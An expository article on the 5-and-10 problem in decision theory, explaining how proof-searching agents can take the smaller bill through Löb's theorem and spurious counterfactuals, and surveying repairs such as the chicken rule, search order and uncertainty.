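# The 5-and-10 problem and the rule that counterfactual conclusions are true

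## The choice between five and ten dollars and the terms needed to analyse it

The 5-and-10 problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose between actions. An agent may take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about how much money it gets, so it should take the ten. But when the agent is a program that can inspect its own code and reason about what that code will do, several natural ways of writing down this reasoning lead it to take the five.

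Much of the work on the problem appeared on LessWrong, an online forum with its own wiki, or came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Embedded Agency*, two of the institute's researchers, Demski and Garrabrant (2019), say this small choice interests them because it exposes a confusion about what it means to work out the consequences of an action, not because they worry that future machines will run into trouble by inferring their own actions. The confusion persists even when the agent knows everything about the world and only has to pick the larger pile of money.

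### A program inside the program it tries to control

The exact version has two programs. The agent, A, takes no input and returns 5 or 10. The world, U, runs A and returns the agent's payoff. In Demski and Garrabrant's version, U returns whatever A returns.

```
U():
    if A() = 10: return 10
    if A() = 5:  return 5
```

A can read the source code of both programs, including its own. Quining, a standard programming trick, gives a program access to its own text. The task is to write A so that it takes the larger bill. Slepnev (2010) posed the general form of this task in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, asking for an agent that makes the world program return as high a value as possible, for many different worlds and without knowing beforehand what the world program looks like.

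The task is trivial for an agent outside its world. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of Alexei, who is playing a video game. The game is a function from button presses to pictures on a screen, and Alexei is not part of it. An agent in his position can treat the payoff as a function f of the action, compute f(5) = 5 and f(10) = 10, and choose the action with the higher value. A programmer comparing candidate agents can do the same by running U with a program that returns 5 and then with one that returns 10.

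A cannot do this so easily, because U has no input for it to vary. Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, suggests replacing every call to the agent inside the world program with the agent's code. The result is a single program without parameters, whose text alone determines its output. A's code likewise determines A's output before anyone runs it. If the code yields 10, then "A takes $5" is false in the way a wrong sum is false, and if it yields 5, the same holds of "A takes $10". So at least one of the two "if I took..." sentences the agent compares has a false first part. Probabilities do not remove the difficulty. The expected value of taking $5 is an average over the cases in which the agent takes $5, and an agent certain of taking $10 gives those cases probability zero, so the calculation gives 0/0.

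Drescher (2009), in the talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, argued that an agent can still make a choice when its action is predetermined. The talk describes a simulated world whose program settles every event in advance. An agent in it has fruit on its right and a cliff on its left. It works out what would happen if it moved left, and this reasoning ensures that it does not move left. For Drescher, choosing is a kind of computation, so an agent with a predetermined action still chooses, just as a machine still adds up a list of numbers when the sum is predetermined. Nesov adds that although A's code settles the output, A normally has not worked out that output before deciding.

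A more practical reply is that A could replace the call to itself in U with 5 and then with 10, and run the program each time. The result of such a replacement is a *substitution counterfactual*, and in the two-bill world it is correct. Nesov shows that it can fail in a version of Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box, and a second box always holds $1,000. In Nesov's code, the prediction comes from a separate program that always has the same output as the agent but need not resemble it. If the agent replaces only the visible call to itself, the prediction doesn't change, and taking both boxes looks $1,000 better whatever the prediction is. Yet an agent that takes both boxes gets $1,000, and one that takes only the closed box gets $1,000,000. The agent therefore has to work out for itself where the world depends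 on its decision. Demski and Garrabrant remark that most of the work is done once somebody has divided a world into an agent and the rest, with a place for the agent to fit.

### Two arguments for taking the five

The LessWrong wiki entry *5-and-10* gives two informal versions of the faulty reasoning. In one, the *money-optimizer argument*, the agent knows that it always takes whichever option is more money. It supposes that it takes the $5 and infers from this that $5 must be more than $10. It concludes that the $5 is the better option and takes it.

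The faulty inference is from "I take the $5" to "the $5 is worth more". It follows logically from the agent's description of itself, but it does not use the amounts printed on the bills, so it gives no information about their value. The agent takes the larger bill only because it first compares the amounts, yet here it infers the result of that comparison from its habit of taking the larger bill. An agent that began by supposing that it takes the $10 would conclude, by the same steps, that the $10 is worth more.

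The agent needed a *counterfactual conditional*, a statement of the form "if I did a, u would follow", written here as a ▷ u. The *counterfactual conclusion* is the u that the agent derives when it supposes that it does a. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the example of a match that nobody ever strikes. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" seems true, but only given background facts such as the presence of oxygen and the dryness of the match. We can't keep all the actual facts, because one of them is that the match did not light. In 1947 the philosopher Nelson Goodman asked which facts to keep, and the question still has no agreed answer. The money-optimizer argument goes wrong by keeping "I take whatever is more" and giving up the fact that five is less than ten. A sensible supposition would keep the amounts and give up the self-description.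 Demski and Garrabrant imagine a person who knows she will take the $10 and asks herself what would happen if she took the $5. She may answer that she would have to be blind. This prediction is odd but harmless, because she still judges the $5 to be the worse bill.

Despite the name, a counterfactual conditional may have a true first part. A doctor can say that if Jones had taken arsenic, he would show exactly the symptoms he now shows, and offer this as evidence that Jones did take arsenic. This matters for choice because an agent compares such conditionals for all its options, including the one it takes. One repair of the agent adds the rule that if a ▷ u holds and the agent does a, then u is true.

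The wiki's other version, also called the *heavy ghost problem*, concerns an agent A that looks for statements of the form "A does X implies that the utility is y" and does the X with the highest y. The agent reasons that it will never take the $5 because $10 is worth more, so "A takes $5" is false. A false statement implies anything, so "A takes $5" implies a utility of a million, or any other number. Since no option can beat that, the agent takes the $5.

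Here "implies" means the *material conditional*, the ordinary if-then of logic, written a → u. It is false only when a is true and u is false. "If Paris is in Norway, then seven is an even number" and "if Paris is in Norway, then seven is an odd number" are therefore both true. Likewise, for an agent that takes the $10, "A takes $5 → U returns 1,000,000" and "A takes $5 → U returns 0" are both true. The agent's mistake in choosing is to read the first of these as a statement of what would happen if it took the $5, which is what a ▷ u expresses.

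The agent also made an earlier mistake in its logic: it assumed that it would never take the $5, which it then took. A reasoner that accepts only truths could not have started from that false premise. But removing the premise does not make it safe to rely on the material conditional. A commenter on Slepnev's post described a world that pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for anything else, and an agent that gets its probabilities from a malicious source. The source gives 99% to "action 1 → payoff 1" and to "action 2 → payoff 5". The agent takes action 2 and receives 5. Both statements are now true, the second because the payoff was 5 and the first because the agent did not take action 1. Demski and Garrabrant call a claim like the first a *spurious counterfactual*. It is wrong about what an action would bring, and it is never refuted because believing it keeps the agent from taking the action.

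The most popular philosophical account of counterfactuals, due to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, does not solve the agent's problem either. On this account, a counterfactual is true when its second part holds in the closest possible worlds where its first part holds, meaning those most similar to the actual world. This works for the match, since somebody strikes it in some possible worlds. But if A's code yields 10, no possible world contains a run of the same code that yields 5. Lewis's definition counts a counterfactual as true when its first part holds in no accessible world, so "if A had returned 5, U would have returned a million" is again true. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that an agent of this kind needs *counterlogicals*, conditionals about logically impossible suppositions, and that this requirement rules out most existing accounts. For this reason, a ▷ u is best treated as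 a statement of its own, not defined in terms of → or possible worlds.

### What a program can prove about itself

Whether the heavy ghost argument is a problem for an algorithm depends on what the algorithm can deduce about itself, as noted on LessWrong. Stating this precisely requires a definition of deduction.

A *proof* in a formal theory is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a stated rule, so a machine can check it line by line. *Peano arithmetic*, or PA, is the usual formal theory of the whole numbers, with axioms for zero, the next number, addition, multiplication and induction. For example, PA has a short proof that 2 + 2 = 4. Because numbers can encode programs and the steps of their computations, PA can also express statements about what programs return. One such statement is "A() = 10 → U() = 10", which PA can prove using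 only the text of U. The arrow is the material conditional.

Mathematicians generally take PA to be *sound*, meaning that every sentence PA proves is true. An agent that relies only on PA proofs therefore seems safe from the heavy ghost. If it found a proof that it never takes the $5, it could go on to prove that taking the $5 implies an enormous payoff. Given enough time to search, it would then take the $5, so PA would have proved a falsehood, which soundness rules out. Slepnev used this kind of reasoning to explain why his agent, though it has complete access to its own code, never runs into the contradiction hidden in the options it does not take.

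The safety is incomplete, and the reason has to do with proofs about proofs. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, distinguishes two statements that are easy to confuse. "PA ⊢ P" is an assertion that we make from outside the theory: there is a PA proof that ends in P. But a number can encode a proof, so there is also a sentence of arithmetic to the effect that some number encodes a PA proof of P. This sentence, written □P, belongs to PA's own language and can appear as a line in a PA proof. The sign □ is the *provability box*. For example, □(2 + 2 = 4) is a true sentence about numbers, because there is a number that encodes a proof of 2 + 2 = 4. (Lewis wrote his counterfactual as □→, which has nothing to do with provability.)

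*Löb's theorem* links the two. For any sentence P:

if PA ⊢ (□P → P), then PA ⊢ P.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves "if P is provable, then P" only for those P that it also proves. For example, if P is 0 = 1, the sentence □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent to the claim that PA is consistent, and if PA proved that claim, it would also prove 0 = 1. Levine stresses that the theorem applies only when PA itself proves "if P is provable, then P", and that our own belief that PA is reliable does not meet this condition.

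The theorem bears on choice because a program that acts on proofs can satisfy this condition. Levine's example is FairBot, a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, though both would do better if both cooperated. FairBot cooperates if and only if it finds a PA proof that its opponent cooperates. Suppose two FairBots play each other, and let P be "both cooperate". If PA proves P, each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and P is true. PA can verify this, so it proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves P, and both programs cooperate. This outcome is good for both players. An agent choosing between two bills may also act on proofs, but for some such agents, the sentence that becomes provable in this way leads them to take the five.

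### What counts as success

The program "return 10" always takes the ten-dollar bill, but it doesn't solve the problem, because it ignores the payoffs. This is easier to see when the actions have names that differ from the payoffs. *A model of UDT without proof limits* (2012), a LessWrong post on updateless decision theory (in which an agent follows the plan that looked best before it learned anything), describes a world program U in which action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10. A program that always returns 2 gets 10 here, but it would get 5 if the payoffs were swapped. A successful agent works out from the text of U which action leads to which payoff, so its action changes when the payoffs do.

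A programmer could pass the test on these two worlds by writing a lookup table with one entry for each, so Slepnev requires the agent to do well in a variety of worlds that its designer did not foresee.

The criterion does not require every conditional the agent relies on to be true in some further sense. Suppose that the agent proves "action 1 → 5" and "action 2 → 1,000" and takes action 2. The world then returns 1,000, which confirms the statement about action 2. As a commenter on Slepnev's post pointed out, the statement about action 1 is not tested in this way, because the agent never takes that action. When discussing how to compare agents, Slepnev answered that we can see where the world program ends and the agent begins, even though the agent cannot. We can put different agents into the same world and compare what the world returns.

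## How a sound proof search can end up taking five dollars

FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself because each copy acts on a proof about the other. An agent choosing between two bills can act on proofs about itself in much the same way, and Demski and Garrabrant give a short program of this kind that takes the $5. If A stands for what the agent returns and U for what the world returns, the program is:

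```
A():
    for some time, search for proofs of sentences of the form
        "(A = 5 → U = x) ∧ (A = 10 → U = y)",  x and y from {0, 5, 10}
    if the search finds one with x > y: return 5
    otherwise: return 10
```

The sign ∧ means "and", and the world is again the program that returns whatever A returns. The agent takes the ten unless it finds a proof that the five pays more. If it searches for long enough, it always takes the five. This is surprising because the five does not pay more and PA proves only truths, so we would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the ten.

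### The derivation

The search succeeds on this sentence:

P = (A = 5 → U = 5) ∧ (A = 10 → U = 0)

Suppose for now that the search would find any proof of P that exists. Since PA can express the code of both programs, it can prove each of the following lines.

1. □P → A = 5. If P has a proof, the agent finds one. In P, x is 5 and y is 0, so the agent returns 5.
2. A = 5 → U = 5. This follows from the code of U.
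3. A = 5 → not (A = 10). A program returns only one value.
4. A = 5 → (A = 10 → U = 0). By line 3, "A = 10" is false if A = 5, and a material conditional with a false first part is true.
5. A = 5 → P. Lines 2 and 4 supply the two halves of P.
6. □P → P. This combines lines 1 and 5.
7. P. This follows from line 6 by Löb's theorem.

So P has a proof, the agent finds it, and the agent returns 5.

None of these lines depends on how much the agent would get for taking the ten, so the agent would still take the five if the second bill were worth a million dollars.

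The world pays 10 whenever A takes the ten, so P is true exactly when A does not take the ten. Line 6 therefore amounts to "if I can prove that I take the five, I take the five". *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*, a forum post, gives a simpler case with the same structure, in which an agent drinks coffee by default but does something disastrous if it can prove that it will. By Löb's theorem it can prove this, so it does the disastrous thing. A proof that an agent will do something is not a reason for doing it, but the two-bill agent treats it as one, even though no line of its code states that rule.

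The same argument does not prove that the agent takes the ten. A commenter on Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), an earlier version of their text, tried the argument with the mirror image of P, "(A = 5 → U = 0) ∧ (A = 10 → U = 10)". It fails at line 1. The agent returns 10 only if it finds no proof that favours the five, so PA would have to show that if the mirror image has a proof, P has none. If PA is consistent, the two sentences can't both have proofs, because together they imply that A returns neither 5 nor 10. But PA cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot complete this step. Demski said in the same discussion that the asymmetry comes from the agent's source code. An agent that looked for reasons to take the ten, with the five as its default, would take the ten by the same circular argument.

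Another commenter there doubted that anything had gone wrong, since the program as written is not claimed to maximise its payoff. Demski answered that an agent design is supposed to do well, and that someone had once seriously proposed a similar design.

### Why soundness does not help

Everything PA has proved here is true. The agent takes the five and receives $5, so the first half of P is true. It does not take the ten, so the second half, "A = 10 → U = 0", is also true. As before, the agent's mistake is to read a material conditional as a counterfactual.

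Soundness protected the agent from the heavy ghost because that argument started from a falsehood. Here, PA proves that the agent will not take the ten, which is true only because the agent acts on the proof. Soundness does not protect against such self-fulfilling proofs.

Fallenstein's *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a note from a December 2013 workshop, attributes the problem to how the agent compares actions. If an agent takes action a, a system such as PA can prove that it does by following the computation. It can then disprove that the agent takes any other action b, so it can prove "the agent does b → the payoff is n" for every n. An agent that chooses the action with the highest proved payoff relies on such statements for every action it rejects, but because they are true for every n, they give it no information about what those actions would yield.

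Fallenstein contrasts this with an agent, due to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, that takes an action only after proving that the action achieves a fixed goal. Suppose the goal is a payoff of at least 7. If the agent took the five because it had proved "A = 5 → U ≥ 7", soundness would require the payoff to be at least 7, but it would be 5. A sound system therefore never proves this. The agent can rely on soundness because the only conditional it uses is about the action it actually takes.

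An agent that settles for a fixed goal would avoid the problem, but it would not look for the best action. The problem can also arise for agents that don't prove that any action is the best, which realistic agents can rarely do. Fallenstein describes a more modest agent, the *meliorizer*, which has a fallback action and departs from it only if it proves that another action pays more. When the ten is the fallback and the five is the alternative, this is the same design as Demski and Garrabrant's agent. To prove that the five is an improvement, the meliorizer needs a statement about the payoff of the ten, and any such statement is true once it has taken the five.

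### Provable, and found by the search

So far the derivation has assumed that if P has a proof, the agent finds it. The forum post *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* disputes this, arguing that "the agent proves P" can mean either that a proof of P exists in the theory or that the agent's own search finds one, and that only the search determines what the agent does.

The difference matters most for an agent that stops at the first proof comparing the two bills and takes the bill that proof favours. Even if P has a proof, the search may first find a proof of the correct sentence, "(A = 5 → U = 5) ∧ (A = 10 → U = 10)". The agent would then take the ten, so line 1 would be false. To restore line 1, PA would have to prove that no proof favouring the ten comes earlier, which the post says is impossible. If the agent is instead built to look only for P, line 1 holds, but the author no longer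 finds the result interesting, because someone has in effect programmed the agent to take at most $5.

Demski and Garrabrant's program is close to the agent that looks only for P. It ignores every proof in favour of the ten, so such a proof cannot interrupt the search. The post's version would run forever if it never found P, but Demski and Garrabrant's has a time limit. It could therefore fail to find P even if P is provable, because the proof could be too long for the search to reach.

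*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) closes this gap. Critch measures the length of a proof in characters and writes □ₖP for "P has a proof of at most k characters". The proof system is PA or something similar. A proof may introduce abbreviations, and numbers are written in binary, so even a very large k takes up little space.

The ordinary theorem does not carry over if one just puts a limit on the box. For any particular k, PA can prove "if 0 = 1 has a proof of at most k characters, then 0 = 1", because it can check the finitely many short proofs and find that none of them ends in 0 = 1. Yet PA does not prove 0 = 1. What PA cannot do is prove this for all k at once. Critch's theorem therefore concerns a statement p(k) that contains the limit as a variable:

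if PA ⊢ for all k, □f(k) p(k) → p(k),
then, for some number m, PA ⊢ for all k > m, p(k).

Here f(k) is the permitted length of the proofs, and the theorem requires it to grow fast enough as k increases.

Critch applies the theorem to FairBotₖ, a version of FairBot that searches only proofs of up to k characters and defects if the search fails. For large k, two FairBotₖs cooperate with each other. This is surprising because each seems to be waiting for the other to move first, which suggests that both will run out of time and defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, and all of them got it wrong at first, as Critch had.

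The same reasoning applies to the choice between the two bills. Let Aₖ be Demski and Garrabrant's agent when it searches every proof of at most k characters, and let P(k) be the sentence P about Aₖ. If P(k) has a proof within the limit, Aₖ finds it and takes the five, and P(k) is then true by lines 2 to 5. This argument is the same for every k, so PA can prove it for all k at once, as the theorem requires. By the theorem, P(k) is true for every k above some number m. For each such k, Aₖ takes the five, because P(k) would be false if it took the ten.

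If the search limit is low enough, the agent finds no relevant proof and takes the ten by default. So the agent does worse when its designer allows a longer search, and a designer who tested only short searches would miss the problem. In a blog post on the theorem, *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch concludes that infinite computational resources are not the cause of this sort of behaviour.

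### When the agent acts on the first proof it finds

Critch's theorem does not justify line 1 for an agent that also accepts proofs in favour of the ten. Demski and Garrabrant concede that they "slightly cheated" by having the agent take the five if it finds a proof in favour of it and the ten by default. They say that if an agent takes whichever bill the first proof favours, the outcome depends on the order of the search.

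Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, had already flagged the steps that the forum post objects to. The agent in this paper proves a separate conditional for each action, and two steps in the derivation of the failure go from "a proof exists" to "the agent finds it". These steps cannot always be valid, because one could then exchange the two bills and prove that the agent takes the ten, and PA would be inconsistent. They are valid if the agent knows enough about its own search order, for instance that it would find a proof of "A = 10 → U = 0" before a proof of any other payoff for the ten.

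To study the effect of order by itself, Benson-Tilsen gives the agent a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any sentence has a PA proof, so the agent never misses a proof that exists. For each action, the agent goes down a list of possible payoffs and records the first one that PA proves the action leads to. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff, using a fixed rule to break ties.

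Benson-Tilsen proves that, for each action, the agent always records either the true payoff or the first payoff on that action's list. When the first payoff is not the true one, the agent records it only if PA proves that the agent will not take the action, because every conditional about the action is then provable. One can calculate which action the agent takes from the true payoffs and the first payoff on each list.

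Suppose the possible payoffs are 0, 5 and 10, and the agent checks the payoff 0 first for the ten-dollar bill and 5 first for the five. If PA proves that the agent does not take the ten, the agent records 0 for the ten. It records 5 for the five in any case, so it takes the five. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves "if it is provable that the agent does not take the ten, it does not take the ten". By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that the agent does not take the ten, and the agent takes the five.

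If the agent first looks for a proof that taking the ten yields 10, the argument fails, because a proof that it will not take the ten would lead it to record a payoff of 10 for the ten. Benson-Tilsen's theorem then shows that the agent takes the ten. An agent that tries payoffs upward from 0 for both bills takes whichever bill its tie-breaking rule favors, so a rule for choosing between equal payoffs can cost it five dollars, which few programmers would expect.

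The forum post is right that the seven lines do not show that every proof-searching agent takes the five, but it wrongly suggests that only an agent built to look for one arbitrary sentence can fail this way. Benson-Tilsen's agent considers every possible payoff for both bills and takes the action that comes out better, and it still takes the five under some search orders. But the oracle is unrealistic, so it is still unclear whether an ordinary program that accepts any good argument can fail in the same way.

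### A supplier of valid but misleading proofs

Slepnev, who posts on LessWrong as cousin_it, constructed such a program in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012). He credits Fallenstein with first pointing out that spurious proofs endanger agents of this type, and wrote the post after others had asked for a formal version. (UDT is updateless decision theory.)

Slepnev separates the search for a proof from the decision to act on it. The agent receives a proof from another program, Q, and checks it. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is the best available, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it works on the problem itself. Action 1 yields 5 here, and any other action yields 10.

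```
U():
    if A(Q()) = 1: return 5
    return 10

A(proof):
    if the proof is valid and shows, for some a and u, that
        A(Q()) = a → U() = u,  and  A(Q()) ≠ a → U() ≤ u:
            return a
    otherwise: decide by other means
```

The separate program Q solves a problem in Slepnev's first attempt, where the proof had to contain statements about what the agent does when given that very proof. A proof can't contain a
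full copy of itself plus other text, but it can contain the short text of a program that generates it.

Let X be the sentence "A(Q()) = 1 → U() = 5, and A(Q()) ≠ 1 → U() ≤ 5". Slepnev writes Q so that it goes through all proofs in order until it finds a proof of X, and returns that proof. Q skips proofs of anything else, so if X has a proof, Q will find one. The agent then checks the proof, finds it valid and takes action 1. The payoff is 5, so the first half of X is true, and the second half is true because its condition, A(Q()) ≠ 1, is false. PA can prove all of this, so it proves □X → X, and by Löb's theorem it proves X. Q therefore finds a proof of X, and the agent takes action 1 and gets 5.

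This example answers the objection more directly than an agent written to look for P. The agent has no preference for action 1 in its code, and would accept a valid proof that any action is the best. All the bias is in Q, which never supplies an invalid proof, so checking the proofs more carefully would not help. Slepnev concludes that such an agent cannot rely on just any source of valid mathematical arguments, because valid arguments can lead it to choose arbitrary actions.

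Q is malicious by design, but an ordinary theorem prover might behave like Q by accident. As Demski remarks in the discussion of *Decision Theory*, people who build theorem provers usually think of the proofs as fixed before the search begins. They do not expect the order of the search to affect which theorems about the agent are true.

### Why searching short proofs first is no general cure

An obvious precaution is to search short proofs before long ones, and with the two bills this works. The world program makes it plain that taking the five leads to 5 and taking the ten leads to 10, so PA has a short proof of both. The spurious proof is longer because it has to go through Löb's theorem. The search therefore finds the correct pair of payoffs first, and the agent takes the ten.

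The advantage disappears when the world is harder to predict. Slepnev has the world carry out a long and complicated computation before it returns 10. Any natural proof that the better action pays 10 has to follow this computation, so it gets longer. The spurious proof stays about the same length, because it needs only the branch that returns 5 and the fact that the agent doesn't enter the other one. Demski and Garrabrant make the same point about a world that has more complicated code but provably behaves exactly like the original. The shortest proof there bypasses the complications and is spurious.

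This argument is less rigorous than the construction with Q. If an agent stops at its first proof, PA must still prove that no proof favouring the other action comes earlier, and comparing rough proof lengths does not establish this. But the argument removes the reason for trusting short proofs. They had an advantage because the two-bill world is simple, and an agent is most likely to need a proof search in worlds that are not simple.

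Slepnev adds a case in which the mistake is hard to notice from the agent's choices alone. If the long computation ends in a payoff of 0 instead of 10, action 1 is the best choice, but the agent may still choose it because of the spurious proof.

A short proof also doesn't guarantee that a conditional is the right counterfactual. Garrabrant had informally conjectured that we could use the lengths of proofs to determine what follows from a counterfactual supposition. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a world in which action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not, while action 2 pays 5. The agent takes action 1 if it finds a PA proof of "A = 1 → U = 10" within a length limit n, and otherwise takes action 2. Since PA is presumably consistent, we would expect action 1 to pay 10 if the agent took it.

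PA nevertheless has a short proof that action 1 does not lead to 10. Suppose that A = 1 and U = 10. Then PA is consistent, since otherwise the payoff would be 0. The agent took action 1, so its search must have succeeded, which means that PA proves "A = 1 → U = 10". PA can also prove that A = 1 by running the agent, so it proves that U = 10, and from this it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency, which contradicts the supposition. So "A = 1 → U = 0" is provable, and the length of its proof grows only with the logarithm of n.

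"A = 1 → U = 10" also has a proof, because one can run the agent, see that it takes action 2, and conclude that the conditional is true because its first part is false. But this proof must be longer than n. If it were shorter, the agent would find it and take action 1, and the two conditionals would then give a contradiction. So the agent takes action 2 and receives 5, and the intuitive conditional has a much longer proof than the other one.

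The post locates the fault in the step from "the agent took action 1" to "its search must have succeeded". The step is logically valid, but it reasons backwards from the action to its cause. When we ask what would happen if the agent took action 1, we want to follow the action's effects without changing its causes. The standard way to do this in causal models is to cut the links between an event and its causes before working out its effects. The author sees no good analogue of this operation yet for logical reasoning.

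## Repairs that keep the ordinary if-then

In the two-bill world, a spurious proof always comes with a proof that the agent will not take the ten. PA proves "A = 10 → U = 10" from the code of U, so if it also proves "A = 10 → U = 0", it proves A ≠ 10. One possible repair is to keep the material conditional and change the agent so that nobody, including the agent, can be certain in advance which bill it will reject. An agent that works with probabilities needs something similar, because it cannot condition on an action to which it gives probability zero.

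### The chicken rule

Nesov added a clause to the agent's program that makes A ≠ 10 unprovable. Before the agent compares any payoffs, it checks whether PA proves that it will not take some action, and if so, it immediately takes that action. Benson-Tilsen reports that this strategy goes by the name of "playing chicken", after the game in which two drivers race towards each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. With a halting oracle, the program is:

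```
A():
    for a = 10, then a = 5:
        if PA proves "A ≠ a": return a
    for each a, find a payoff u such that PA proves "A = a → U = u"
    return the action with the highest u
```

If PA proved A ≠ 10, the agent would find the proof in its first step and take the ten, so PA would have proved a falsehood. Since PA is sound, it has no such proof, and the same argument rules out a proof of A ≠ 5. The agent therefore gets past the first step without acting. PA cannot prove "A = 10 → U = 0" either, because it proves "A = 10 → U = 10", and the two together imply A ≠ 10. The only payoff PA can prove for the ten is 10, and the only one for the five is 5, so the agent takes the ten.

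The Löb derivation of the spurious sentence P now fails at its first line, the claim that the agent takes the five if P has a proof. For the earlier agent, this claim held, and taking the five made P true. With the new agent, a proof of P would give a proof of A ≠ 10, so the agent would take the ten and make P false.

An agent without an oracle must run the first search long enough to combine the two conditionals about the ten. If it stops too early, it can miss the proof of A ≠ 10 and still find a spurious conditional afterwards.

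The order of the search can serve the same purpose as the extra clause. If every list of payoffs in Benson-Tilsen's model starts with the highest possible one, a spurious proof can make an action look better than it is but never worse, so the agent has no reason to reject a good action. Benson-Tilsen proves that no other search order guarantees these agents the best result if the designer knows only which actions and payoffs are possible.

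Benson-Tilsen is nevertheless dissatisfied with the rule because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its own program would keep the clause.

### A world in which the chicken rule leads to the five

The clause never takes effect if PA is sound, but PA cannot prove this. To prove that it has no proof of A ≠ 10, PA would have to prove its own consistency, since an inconsistent theory proves everything. A small change to the world turns this gap into a wrong choice:

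```
U():
    if A() = 5: return 5
    if PA proves "A ≠ 10": return 0
    return 10
```

PA does not prove A ≠ 10 for an agent with the chicken rule, so we would expect this agent to get $10 if it took the ten. But it takes the five. Let C be the sentence "if A = 10, then PA proves A ≠ 10", and suppose that PA proves C. Then PA also proves "A = 10 → U = 0", because the world pays 0 if the agent takes the ten when PA proves A ≠ 10. The agent can take the ten in only two ways. If it takes the ten by the chicken rule, PA has proved A ≠ 10. If it takes the ten after comparing payoffs, it must have found a proof that the ten pays at least 5, which together with "A = 10 → U = 0" gives a proof of A ≠ 10. So C is true if PA proves it. PA can carry out this argument, so by Löb's theorem it proves C.

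PA then proves "A = 10 → U = 0" even though it does not prove A ≠ 10. The agent finds a payoff of 0 for the ten and 5 for the five, and takes the five. Taking the ten is consistent with PA, but only through the chicken rule, and in that case the ten is worthless. The rule keeps the supposition "I take the ten" possible, as intended, but it also determines what the agent finds under that supposition.

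Benson-Tilsen's guarantee does not cover this world, because it assumes that PA can prove the true payoff of every action. The payoffs in this world also depend on what PA can prove about the agent, which one may think unfair. However, in problems with predictors, payoffs depend on what the predictors can work out about the agent, and proof-based agents were designed partly to deal with such problems.

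### Leong's objections

Chris Leong raises two other objections in *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe*. In one, an agent always pictures a number just before choosing it, and at no other time. From scans of the agent's brain, we might prove that it will picture a 5 without first proving that it will take the five. We might also prove that if it takes the ten, it will have pictured a 10. If it took the ten, it would then have pictured both numbers, which is a contradiction, and from a contradiction we can derive any payoff for the ten. Leong argues that the chicken rule does not prevent this, because we have proved only what the agent will picture, not which action it will take.

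The other objection replaces the picture with a perfect predictor. We might prove from the scans and the workings of the predictor that it will predict the five. But if the agent took the ten, the predictor would have predicted the ten, so supposing that the agent takes the ten implies that it predicts both the five and the ten.

In the comments, a reader asked why the agent should picture both numbers. The reader preferred to imagine two possible worlds, one in which the agent pictures and takes the five and one in which it pictures and takes the ten. Leong replied that the agent does take the five and is considering what would happen if it took the ten. The reader accepted this but thought the picturing sounded like a mental quirk and nothing fundamental.

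The predictor version answers the complaint about quirks, but neither objection accounts for how much the chicken rule covers. The rule does not depend on the order in which the agent proves things. If PA proves that the agent pictures only a 5, and also that taking the ten would require picturing a 10, then PA proves A ≠ 10. An agent with an oracle would find this out and take the ten, so a sound theory cannot prove both statements about such an agent. If somebody showed it scans that implied it would take the five, it would take the ten, and the scans would be inaccurate. Demski and Garrabrant similarly point out that if a person decides to do the opposite of whatever a predictor tells her, either the predictor is not accurate or it doesn't share its prediction.

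The objections do apply to an agent that looks only for short proofs of A ≠ 10 and misses one that uses the picture. They also apply to an agent that relies on strong evidence, such as brain scans, because it may become almost certain of its choice without proving anything. Leong calls the rule a hack that rules out one contradiction and leaves open how to construct counterfactuals. The world that pays 0 when PA proves A ≠ 10 supports this verdict better than either of Leong's own examples, because in that world the rule works as intended and the agent still takes the five.

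### Why a little uncertainty does not help

Demski and Garrabrant say that people often propose uncertainty about hardware as a solution, but that it often fails. The idea is that a realistic agent doesn't need such a rule because, even if it knows its source code perfectly, it can't know its hardware perfectly, so it is never completely certain what it will do.

Suppose an agent is only 95% sure that it is in the two-bill world, and thinks that in the remaining 5% either bill might bring anything from $0 to $10. Suppose it also has a proof that, if it is in the two-bill world, the five pays $5 and the ten pays $0. The ten is worth at most 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 10 = $0.50, and the five is worth at least 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 0 = $4.75, so the agent takes the five whatever it believes about the other 5%. Within the two-bill world, a proof of this spurious sentence about the payoffs would therefore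 still make the sentence true, and the derivation by Löb's theorem still works. With these amounts, the agent's doubt would have to reach one third before it could change the choice.

An agent may instead be unsure whether it will carry out its own decision. This removes the division by zero, because the agent now gives taking the ten a small positive probability. But a conditional probability can be well defined and still be useless for choosing an action. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left of two paths. A cosmic ray might damage its circuits and send it right, but it would then be insane, which would have many other bad consequences. The agent concludes that going right is bad and goes left, which is a mistake if this reasoning is why it always goes left.

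The same thing can happen with the two bills. Suppose the agent takes the ten only when a cosmic ray has damaged it, and a damaged agent always drops the bill down a drain. The expected payoff given that it takes the ten is then 0, which is the correct average over all the cases in which it does so. The undamaged agent compares 0 with 5 and takes the five, so only damaged agents take the ten, and the average stays at 0. The agent wanted to know what it would get by taking the ten while undamaged, and the conditional probability contains no information about that.

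The chicken rule is also hard to carry over to probabilities. In the obvious version, the agent takes any action that has probability zero. Benson-Tilsen points out that in one framework for assigning probabilities to logical statements, this may only raise the action's probability to an infinitesimal, a number greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number.

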